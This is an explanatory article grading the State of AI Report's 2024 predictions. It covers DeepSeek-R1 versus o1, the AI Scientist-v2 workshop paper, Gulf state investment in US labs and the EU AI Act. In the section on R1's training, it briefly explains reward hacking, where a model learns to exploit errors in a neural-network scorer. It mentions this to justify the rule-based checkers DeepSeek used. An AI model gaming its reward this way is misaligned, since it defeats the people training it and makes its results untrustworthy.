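# The State of AI Report's 2024 predictions for 2025 and how they were graded

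## What did the report predict in October 2024, and how did it grade itself?

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence, usually released in October. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist, has published it since 2018. Ian Hogarth was his co-author until 2022, according to Benaich's *Full Reference for LLMs*. Each edition covers research, industry, politics and safety and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich grades in the following edition. The 2024 list, published on 10 October 2024, had ten predictions. On 9 October 2025, Benaich counted five of them as fulfilled.

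Benaich also invests in the industry he writes about. Air Street Capital, which he founded in 2019 and which produces the report, buys stakes in young AI companies. Its third fund raised $232 million, making it the largest European venture fund run by a single partner, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026). The firm's own publication, Air Street Press, lists Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Profluent and Poolside among the firm's holdings. Near the end of *State of AI Report* (2024), Benaich and his Air Street colleague Alex Chalmers disclosed that they were investors in or advisers to companies whose work they cited, and referred readers to the firm's portfolio page for the names. One of these holdings was later used in grading: Poolside's model releases, along with Nvidia's, are part of the published evidence for a prediction graded correct on the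 following year's list. None of the four holdings appears in the reasons for the grades for the 2024 predictions.

The 2024 edition came out about a month after OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Benaich and Chalmers cited OpenAI's own figures for a competition mathematics test, where o1 scored 83.83 and the earlier GPT-4o scored 13.4, and noted that o1 cost three to four times as much to use. They also thought that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had caught up with the best proprietary systems, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. They saw no close competitor to Nvidia in chips. Benaich wrote in the launch essay for Air Street Press (2024) that AI researchers used Nvidia's hardware more than eleven times as much as that of all its peers combined. Predictions 5 and 6 follow fairly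 directly from these observations.

### The ten predictions

The quotations below come from the October 2024 slide, joined by a few linking words. The grades and reasons are paraphrased from the project's online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. A grade of partial means that the prediction had the right direction but failed one of its conditions.

| No. | Prediction | Grade | Published reason |
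|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A $10B+ investment from a sovereign state" goes "into a US large AI lab" and "invokes national security review." | Partial | State-backed projects such as Saudi Arabia's Humain and Stargate in the UAE are infrastructure partnerships, not direct investments in labs. |
| 2 | What "will go viral (e.g. App Store Top-100)" is "an app or website created solely by someone with no coding ability." | Hit | Formula Bot, built with the no-code tool Bubble, drew 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months. |
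| 3 | "Frontier labs implement meaningful changes to data collection practices" and do so "after cases begin reaching trial." | Hit | Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion; OpenAI has paid content partnerships. |
| 4 | "Early EU AI Act implementation ends up softer than anticipated," and this comes "after lawmakers worry they've overreached." | Partial | The European Commission is phasing in the duties and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. |
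| 5 | "An open source alternative to OpenAI o1 surpasses it" and does so "across a range of reasoning benchmarks." | Hit | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, beat o1 on two mathematics tests and one software test. |
| 6 | "Challengers fail to make any meaningful dent in NVIDIA's market position." | Hit | Nvidia still dominates and no competitor has taken a significant share. |
| 7 | "Levels of investment in humanoids will trail off," and this happens "as companies struggle to achieve product-market fit." | Miss | Investment rose to $3 billion in 2025 from $1.4 billion. |
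| 8 | "Strong results from Apple's on-device research" come in, and this "accelerates momentum around personal on-device AI." | Miss | Apple shipped AI that runs on its devices, but its research did little to drive the trend. |
| 9 | "A research paper generated by an AI Scientist" goes to reviewers and "is accepted at a major ML conference or workshop." | Hit | A workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a paper by the system AI Scientist-v2. |
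| 10 | "Break-out status" goes to "a video game based around interacting with GenAI-based elements." | Miss | Not yet. |

Some of these predictions are easy to misremember. Number 6 favors Nvidia and comes true only if its challengers fail. Number 7 predicts that investment in humanoids will fall. Number 1 requires a security review as well as the money. An early paraphrase also made number 4 stronger than it was. In The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *A Year of Contending Forces* said the report had predicted that European lawmakers would refrain from strict enforcement, but the report's wording was "softer than anticipated".

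The original wording still leaves much to judgement. Only the first prediction sets a required figure. The second mentions the App Store Top-100 only as an example of going viral, and "meaningful", "strong" and "break-out" have no agreed measure.

### How the grading works

The State of AI Report explains its grading rules on a page about its own accuracy. Every prediction gets one of three grades and a one-line justification. A prediction gets a partial if the event happened on a different scale from the one predicted, if it described "the right trend through the wrong actor", or if events approached a threshold without crossing it. The report's team does the grading itself and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

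That advice seems sound, because the distinction between a partial and a miss is not clear. The same page describes the Apple forecast as the cleanest example of picking the right trend and the wrong protagonist. This matches one of the definitions of a partial almost word for word, yet the forecast counts as a miss, the worse grade for the forecasters.

The team publishes two success rates. The strict rate counts only full hits, so the 2024 list scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. The half-credit rate also counts each of the two partial hits as half a hit, which gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. Benaich was using the strict rate when he announced "we scored 5/10" in Air Street Press (2025).

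| List from | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

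The 2024 list is ordinary compared with this record of 69 graded predictions, and it has the same split as the list before it. The next list is the outlier. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, recorded two hits, five partials and three misses for it. Because half of that list was graded partial, its score depends mostly on how much a partial counts.

The 2024 list does stand out in where it failed. Up to and including 2024, the team did best on industry (products, adoption and company behaviour), with a half-credit rate of 75% over ten predictions. The only two outright misses among those ten, on humanoids and Apple, were on the 2024 list. The team did worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, though each had only four predictions.

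The team also promises never to edit a prediction after publication. Benaich (2024) explains in *State of AI Report 2024* that a specific prediction could otherwise drift into a broader one that is easier to satisfy. The team has kept this promise for the 2024 list, whose ten predictions on today's scorecard match the original slide word for word. The scorecard does disclose one change to an older list. A 2023 prediction said that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. The 2024 deck widened this to "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit, largely because the big technology companies were building their own chips.

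### Outside reactions, and two grades that differ

Readers who commented in October 2025 mostly found the self-assessment strict. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called 5 out of 10 "tough but fair" and said it made him confident in the team's grading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought several of the failed predictions were borderline and would not have objected to a score of 7 or 8. Mowshowitz agreed that the team could have got away with 7, but said he would have marked them down for trying. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, in The Batch, was less enthusiastic. It reported that half the predictions had come true "(more or less)" by the team's own count, and mentioned Benaich's unspecified conflicts of interest.

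Mowshowitz also went through the ten grades, and his account differs from the scorecard on two of them. He gave "No" to both the sovereign investment prediction, which he said failed on technicalities, and the EU AI Act prediction, for which he said one could make a case. The scorecard now lists both as partials, and the State of AI Report team says in its rules that "verdicts are never quietly revised".

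The original marks are on slide 10 of the 2025 deck. The archive page for that edition, Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, refers to the slide without repeating the grades. The two versions may differ for innocent reasons. In the previous deck, Benaich and Chalmers used YES, NO and a tilde for cases in between, so the 2025 slide may have had two tildes that Mowshowitz counted as NOs. Or it may have had two plain NOs that became partials when the team gathered eight years of slides into one dataset. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of several borderline "no's", which perhaps fits the second explanation a little better, but people use "no" loosely for anything short of a yes. The evidence here doesn't settle which explanation is right or establish that anyone changed a verdict.

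Counting both grades as misses would leave the strict score at 5 out of 10. It would lower the half-credit rate from 60% to 50% for the 2024 list, and from 57% to 56% for all 69 predictions.

Mowshowitz's account also words one prediction on the following year's list differently from the scorecard, though the other nine match. He gave it as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation" and remarked on the word "unconstitutional". The scorecard describes an order "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", the US Supreme Court, which is harder to satisfy because it needs a ruling. It is also unclear whether the 2025 slide used his wording or the scorecard's.

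### Why the score cannot show calibration

Benaich and Chalmers attached no probabilities to their ten predictions, so readers can count how many came true but can't check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Suppose two forecasters publish the same ten predictions and five come true. The first gave each prediction a 50% chance and the second gave each 90%. Both got 5 out of 10 right, but the first expected five to come true, while the second expected nine and was badly overconfident. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) /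 10, or 0.41.

Probabilities would also show how hard the forecasters thought each prediction was, which people disagree about. The State of AI Report team argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen in a given year. That may be true of a $10 billion investment that triggers a security review, but it is less plausible for Nvidia staying dominant for another twelve months, which Mowshowitz considered a relatively easy call. He said the same of the prediction that an open model would beat o1, but in *The Calls We Got Right*, the team picks that prediction as its best by degree of difficulty.

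Some outsiders tried to assign probabilities to the report's predictions. Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* opened the ten predictions to betting on a forecasting site, with a promise to follow the team's own rulings. This would give the crowd's probabilities rather than the team's, and the results would still depend on how the team graded itself.

Mowshowitz asked GPT-5-Pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, for a probability on each prediction in the following year's list. He reported an expected score of 3.1 hits, though the ten percentages he printed add up to 3.4. He called the list aggressive, whereas *The Year AI Went Industrial* had described the same predictions as mostly "matters of course". The result was two hits and five partials, so the forecast was too high if partials count as failures, but too low if they get half credit, which raises the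 total to 4.5. With partials counted as failures, the printed percentages give a Brier score of about 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything, but answering 20% throughout would have done as well.

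## Did an open model beat o1, and did an AI-written paper pass peer review?

Both predictions count as hits, but both grades rest on narrow results. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 by less than one percentage point on each of the three tests cited in the published reason for the grade. Reviewers scored the AI-written paper high enough for acceptance, but its makers withdrew it before it was formally accepted.

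### What o1 did differently

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company had trained the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can break a problem into steps, correct mistakes and switch approaches. It did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

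The gains were largest in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 questions out of 15. The full version of o1 solved 11.1, or 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and gave few details of how it trained the model, so developers of open models had to work out for themselves how to match its results.

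### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text, and first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone.

For each question, R1-Zero writes 16 answers and a program checks them by fixed rules. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution. In programming, it runs the code on prepared tests. An answer earns one reward for being correct and another for the right format. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

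advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one update.

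Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try alternatives. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the revised version reports a rise to 77.9%.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 itself, the researchers trained the base model in four stages:

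1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many questions, kept only correct answers, and retrained the base model on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing.
4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

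The method depends on reliable checking. When another neural network scores the answers, the model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training, they also used rewards from neural networks, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. They wrote that tasks without a dependable checker, such as writing, remain an open problem for this approach.

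### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The last column converts each gap into a number of questions.

| Benchmark | Subject | R1 | o1 | R1's lead | In questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% | +0.6 | 0.2 of 30 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% | +0.9 | 4.5 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% | +0.3 | 1.5 of 500 |
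| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% | −4.2 | 8 of 198 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 | −32 | n/a |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% | −1.0 | 140 of 14,042 |

The published reason for the grade cites the first three rows. R1 also led on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems (65.9% to 63.4%), and on a reading comprehension test. It was well behind o1 on Aider, a code-editing test (53.3% to 61.7%), and on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (30.1% to 47.0%). The Batch's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* counted R1 ahead on 5 of 11 benchmarks. That count includes Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile, so 5 of 10 is arguably fairer.

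The leads in the table are too small to show that R1 was better. AIME 2024 has 30 questions over two sittings, so one question is worth 3.3 points, more than five times R1's lead. The lead can be smaller than one question because the scores are averages over many attempts. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of such scores as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. A score near 80% on 30 questions therefore has a standard error of about 7 points. The standard error is about 2 points for SWE-bench Verified, where R1 led by 0.3, and just under 1 point for MATH-500, where it led by 0.9. o1's lead on GPQA Diamond is not decisive either, at 4.2 points with a standard error of about 3.

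Benaich gave a similar warning in the 2025 deck, which also contains the grade for this prediction. He noted that a single AIME question shifts the score by more than 3 points and that many reported gains in reasoning fall within the margin of error.

Guo and colleagues also didn't test the two models side by side. They had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports. Differences in prompts or settings could easily produce gaps of this size.

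Another problem with AIME 2024 is that its questions and answers had been online for almost a year when R1 came out, so models may have seen them in training. Balunovic and colleagues, who test models on new competitions as soon as these take place, found strong signs of this contamination for most leading models. Vals AI, which runs the independent *AIME Benchmark*, also found it suspicious that models did much better on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones. However, *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), an earlier blog post about MathArena's first results, found that scores on the new exam were in line with those on the old one. The later analysis by Balunovic and colleagues deserves more weight because it covers more models and competitions. Contamination could have helped o1 as much as R1, so it weakens the AIME comparison without favoring either model.

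Outside testing supports the broader point that R1 was among the best models. In April 2025, Vals AI ranked it third on AIME, behind OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Does R1 satisfy the prediction?

The prediction was that an open model "surpasses" o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". DeepSeek's researchers described R1's performance as "comparable" to o1's, but R1 scored higher on several benchmarks. On a literal reading of the table, that would make the prediction a hit, unless the grader required a clear lead.

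The answer also depends on which o1 the forecasters meant. When they made the prediction, the public could use o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, but not the full o1. R1 beat o1-preview on AIME (79.8% to 44.6%) and Codeforces (2,029 to 1,258), but was slightly behind on GPQA Diamond and MMLU. Beating o1-preview was the easier test, and DeepSeek had come close to passing it by November 2024. According to The Batch's *Reasoning Revealed*, the company reported that its R1-lite-preview beat o1-preview on three of six benchmarks, including AIME.

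Benaich and Chalmers probably meant the full o1. Apart from what looks like a typo in the o1 score, the AIME scores in their 2024 deck match OpenAI's, which were 83.3 for the full o1 and 13.4 for GPT-4o. OpenAI got these scores by taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem. On the same measure, o1-preview scored 56.7.

"Open source" is the loosest term in the prediction. According to Modular's copy of the model card, DeepSeek released R1's parameters under the MIT license, which allows commercial use, modification and training other models on R1's output. DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code, which a stricter definition of open source requires, so R1 is an open-weight model. But the forecasters had used "open" in this looser sense for Meta's Llama 3.1, and it would be harsh to mark them down for it.

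The hit is easier to defend with evidence from the whole twelve months than with R1 alone. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. It averaged 89.3% across four 2025 mathematics competitions in tests by Balunovic and colleagues, close to the 91.3% of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Both models came out after those competitions, so contamination is possible here too. Even so, open models were competing with o1's successors by then.

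Mowshowitz found this call easy and the State of AI Report team ranks it among its hardest, but they seem to be judging different things. R1 settled the question within about three months, and Guo and colleagues wrote that no earlier published method had matched o1's general reasoning. The forecast allowed a year, though, and open developers only had to beat o1, a 2024 model, not OpenAI's newer ones. On those terms, Mowshowitz has the better argument, although R1 came surprisingly quickly.

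Open models have caught up with o1 but not with the best closed models. In October 2025, Benaich wrote that the most intelligent models were still closed, and that the gap had widened with o1-preview, narrowed with R1 and widened again with OpenAI's o3. In December 2026, the strongest public models are still closed and come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind.

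### How the AI Scientist-v2 writes a paper

The prediction about an AI-written paper takes the name "AI Scientist" from a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers. According to Scientific American, the system runs on existing language models, and the team built the software that coordinates them. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which no longer needs people to supply starting code for each topic.

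The system first proposes research ideas and searches a database of academic papers to check whether they are new. It then works on an idea in four stages: a minimal working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove or change one component at a time to see how much each one matters.

Within each stage, the system explores a tree of many versions of an experiment in parallel. For each version, a language model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the version faulty and saves the error message. If it works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the charts. A version is also marked faulty if a plot is misleading or lacks a legend. The system then picks several versions to develop further. Sometimes it picks a faulty one to repair, and otherwise it picks the ones a language model judges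 most promising. The best version becomes the starting point for the next stage, and the system repeats runs to measure how much the results vary.

Finally, the system writes the whole paper in one pass and revises it with a reasoning model such as o1. The image-reading model checks whether the figures match their captions.

### The workshop trial

Sakana's team tested the AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the consent of the conference leadership and the workshop's organizers. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focuses on negative results and unexpected failures. It received 43 submissions, three of them written by the system. The organizers told reviewers beforehand that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out of reviewing such papers.

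People chose the ideas and manuscripts but did not edit the papers. The system produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for more practical topics and got about twenty more. They picked three of these ideas, ran the full system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* made the human role sound smaller by saying that the team "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked three papers.

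One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways by discouraging their internal representations from changing much between steps. The penalty did not help and sometimes made things worse, which suited a workshop on negative results. One reviewer who gave the paper a 6 chose a confidence rating meaning they quite likely did not understand central parts of it.

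The developers were more critical than the reviewers. In the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. One caption described its figure incorrectly, another figure contradicted the text, and the paper cited a textbook instead of the inventors for a well-known type of network. The developers considered this paper a borderline accept for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

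*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main conference. If each of three workshop papers had a 70% chance, about two would be accepted on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97%. The AI Scientist-v2 had one of three accepted, after people selected which manuscripts to submit. That is below average, although three ordinary papers would do no better about a fifth of the time.

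### Was the paper accepted?

Strictly speaking, the AI-written paper was not accepted. Sakana's team had agreed with the organizers beforehand to withdraw any successful AI-generated paper, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for such work. The organizers therefore skipped the meta-review, where they make the final decision. Sakana acknowledged that the organizers could in theory still have rejected the paper. Under the agreement, the conference formally rejected all three papers after the reviews.

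The State of AI Report's rules would have allowed a partial grade for this near miss, but grading it a hit still seems reasonable. The team planned the withdrawal before anyone had seen the scores, and Lu and colleagues report that the organizers would in all likelihood have accepted the paper otherwise. The prediction also named workshops, so their lower standard for acceptance doesn't count against it.

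According to Sakana's announcement, the ICLR 2025 Tiny Papers track accepted another group's partly AI-written papers. However, people had written the related-work sections and polished the language, and the reviewers had on average recommended rejection. A stronger case is a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. Intology announced in May 2025 that the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, had accepted the paper. If Zochi did the research and writing largely by itself, its paper meets the prediction's wording better than Sakana's does. The published reason for the grade mentions only Sakana's paper.

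In March 2026, Nature published an article about the AI Scientist, written by its developers, Lu and colleagues, rather than by the system itself. They also built an automated reviewer and used it to score papers the system had produced with different language models. Newer models produced better papers, and those from the most recent models came close, on average, to borderline quality for a workshop. The automated reviewer is only roughly accurate, though. Its balanced accuracy on 2025 conference papers was 66%, about the same as that of human reviewers, while guessing would give about 50%.

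Researchers still had no settled rules for AI-generated papers when the article appeared. Yamada and colleagues want authors to label every one, and Sakana AI watermarks its own. The forecasters have since been careful about how much the workshop result proves. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* describes it as autonomous research in computational fields, not physical discovery. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* treats workshop acceptance as evidence of progress but not of a meaningful discovery, the harder test the team set in its next list.

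## Were the forecasts on sovereign money, the EU AI Act and training data right?

The grades of "partial" for sovereign money and "hit" for training data both look generous. The "partial" for the EU AI Act is fair for the period the forecast covered, and events in 2026 moved further in the direction the forecasters expected.

### Sovereign money

The prediction was that a state would invest at least $10 billion in a large US lab and that the investment would trigger a national security review. State-backed investors bought shares in US labs during the forecast period, but no known stake reached $10 billion, and no review of these investments became public.

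The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of nine federal departments and offices, would normally conduct such a review. According to its website, the companies usually start by filing a notice. The committee then has 45 days to review the deal and, if necessary, another 45 to investigate it. It can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. Companies can also file a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days.

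Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but they are required when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in certain sensitive US businesses and for some deals involving critical technologies. Compute Law Blog, citing the regulations, defines a substantial interest as 25% or more of the votes. CFIUS can also examine smaller stakes if they come with, for example, a board seat or access to technical secrets.

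The forecasters chose a dollar threshold, but the committee's rules depend mainly on control and access. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $300 billion, $10 billion would have bought about 3% of the company, well below the 25% threshold.

A confidential review is also possible, because CFIUS neither confirms nor denies receiving filings. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24 filings by investors from the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and the subjects of most of them aren't public.

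#### Infrastructure deals and direct stakes

The published reason for the partial grade cites two infrastructure projects, both announced in May 2025. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the PIF, builds data centers in the kingdom. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to run. Both projects put Gulf money into computing capacity in the Gulf rather than a share of a US lab. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in US businesses, so these projects were unlikely to trigger the predicted review, although exporting Nvidia's chips to them required US licenses.

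The published reason leaves out better evidence, which is that Gulf investors were also buying shares in the labs. The most active was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The National (2026) reports that MGX made a "major investment" in OpenAI's 2025 funding round at the $300 billion valuation. SoftBank planned to provide $30 billion of that round, which was for up to $40 billion, so all the other investors together would have supplied about $10 billion.

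Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, invested in Anthropic in September 2025, five weeks before the grading. Its announcement (QIA, 2025) also lists GIC, a Singaporean state fund, among the investors. *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) notes that QIA did not disclose how much it paid. The whole round raised $13 billion from more than a dozen investors, so any one state is unlikely to have supplied $10 billion.

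#### The Cerebras review

The closest match to the predicted review was the CFIUS review of G42's agreement to buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker. The two companies had notified CFIUS voluntarily. In March 2025, Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported that the review was still holding up Cerebras's stock market listing, partly because of American concerns about G42's links to China. Cerebras announced on 31 March that it had resolved all open issues with CFIUS. G42 had provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

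This case can't satisfy the prediction. Cerebras is not an AI lab, the stake was about a thirtieth of the required size, and the company had disclosed its notice in September 2024, before the forecast. The case does show that the forecasters were right to expect Gulf money in American AI to worry Washington, but it also shows how an investor can avoid a review. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 switched to non-voting shares, which did not require one.

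US policy was also becoming more welcoming to some foreign investors. According to A&O Shearman, the Treasury launched a pilot program in 2025 meant to speed up reviews for investors from allied and partner countries.

#### Is "partial" generous?

"Partial" is a generous grade, but it is defensible because Gulf money did reach the labs, though in smaller amounts than predicted. Gulf investment had already begun, however. Arabian Business lists MGX among the investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round, which closed about a week before the forecasters published their list. The prediction added the size of the investment and the security review, and neither happened. Mowshowitz called these technicalities, but they made up most of the forecast.

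#### Investments in 2026

State-backed investors put in much more money in 2026, after the grading. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) gives the sizes of the funding rounds, but most of the investors' own contributions are unknown. HUMAIN (2026) is an exception, and says it invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. w.media's *HUMAIN invests US$ 3 billion in xAI ahead of SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that this made HUMAIN a significant minority shareholder.

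The figures for MGX are only partial. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described talks over "hundreds of millions of dollars". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named eight investors who were to supply about $10 billion in total.

| Reported in 2026 | Investor | Lab | Whole round | Investor's contribution |
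|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | $30 billion | Hundreds of millions under discussion |
| February | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| March | MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | $122 billion | Part of about $10 billion |
| June | MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | $65 billion | Not disclosed |

None of these is a confirmed $10 billion investment. Varghese also reports that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. How much MGX invested to make that gain depends on the price it paid. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's value that day at just under $1.8 trillion. If MGX had bought all its shares at February's valuation of $380 billion, a $20 billion gain would mean it had spent roughly $5 billion. At the later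 valuation of $965 billion, it would have spent more than $20 billion. MGX bought at several prices, so its total spending on Anthropic may or may not have passed $10 billion.

There is still no public sign of the predicted review. In February 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published senators' questions to the Defense Secretary about alleged Chinese investment in SpaceX, which was then acquiring xAI. The questions concerned a different country's investors and did not amount to a review of a sovereign stake in a lab.

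### The EU AI Act

The prediction about the AI Act was that lawmakers would worry they had overreached, and that early implementation would then be softer. The phased duties and voluntary code cited in the published reason for the grade are weak evidence of softening, because both were already in the law when the forecasters made their prediction in October 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a timetable that ran to 2027, and it provided for a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

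| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety checks | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
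| Ban on "nudification" apps | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

Companies can sign the voluntary code and use it to show that they comply with the Act's mandatory duties. Those that refuse must show compliance some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The original Act gave model makers a year before the Commission could fine them, so the lack of fines in the forecast window is not evidence of a retreat either.

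#### The case for a hit

Mowshowitz thought the AI Act forecast was arguably a hit, and the best evidence for that is the political pressure on the Act in 2025. In February, the Commission said it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the AI Act's rules confusing and asked for a pause. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called in September for a pause on the high-risk rules.

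Enforcement was also behind schedule. Benaich wrote in Air Street Press in October 2025 that only three member states were compliant. A law is softer in practice if most countries haven't set up enforcement, although slow administration is not the same as deciding to go easier on companies.

But the Commission publicly rejected a pause in July 2025, and the February bans and the August duties for general-purpose models both started on time. By 9 October 2025, politicians were worried about the Act but had not yet changed its main requirements. "Partial" is therefore the right grade for the forecast period, although the published reason is not the strongest one for it.

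#### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, less than six weeks after the grading, the Commission proposed changing the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table. The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and one year for high-risk AI in regulated products.

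This is much stronger evidence of softening than anything in the published reason. The first half of the prediction would have been a clear hit if the forecast had covered two years, but it does not count as one for a forecast that ended in October 2025.

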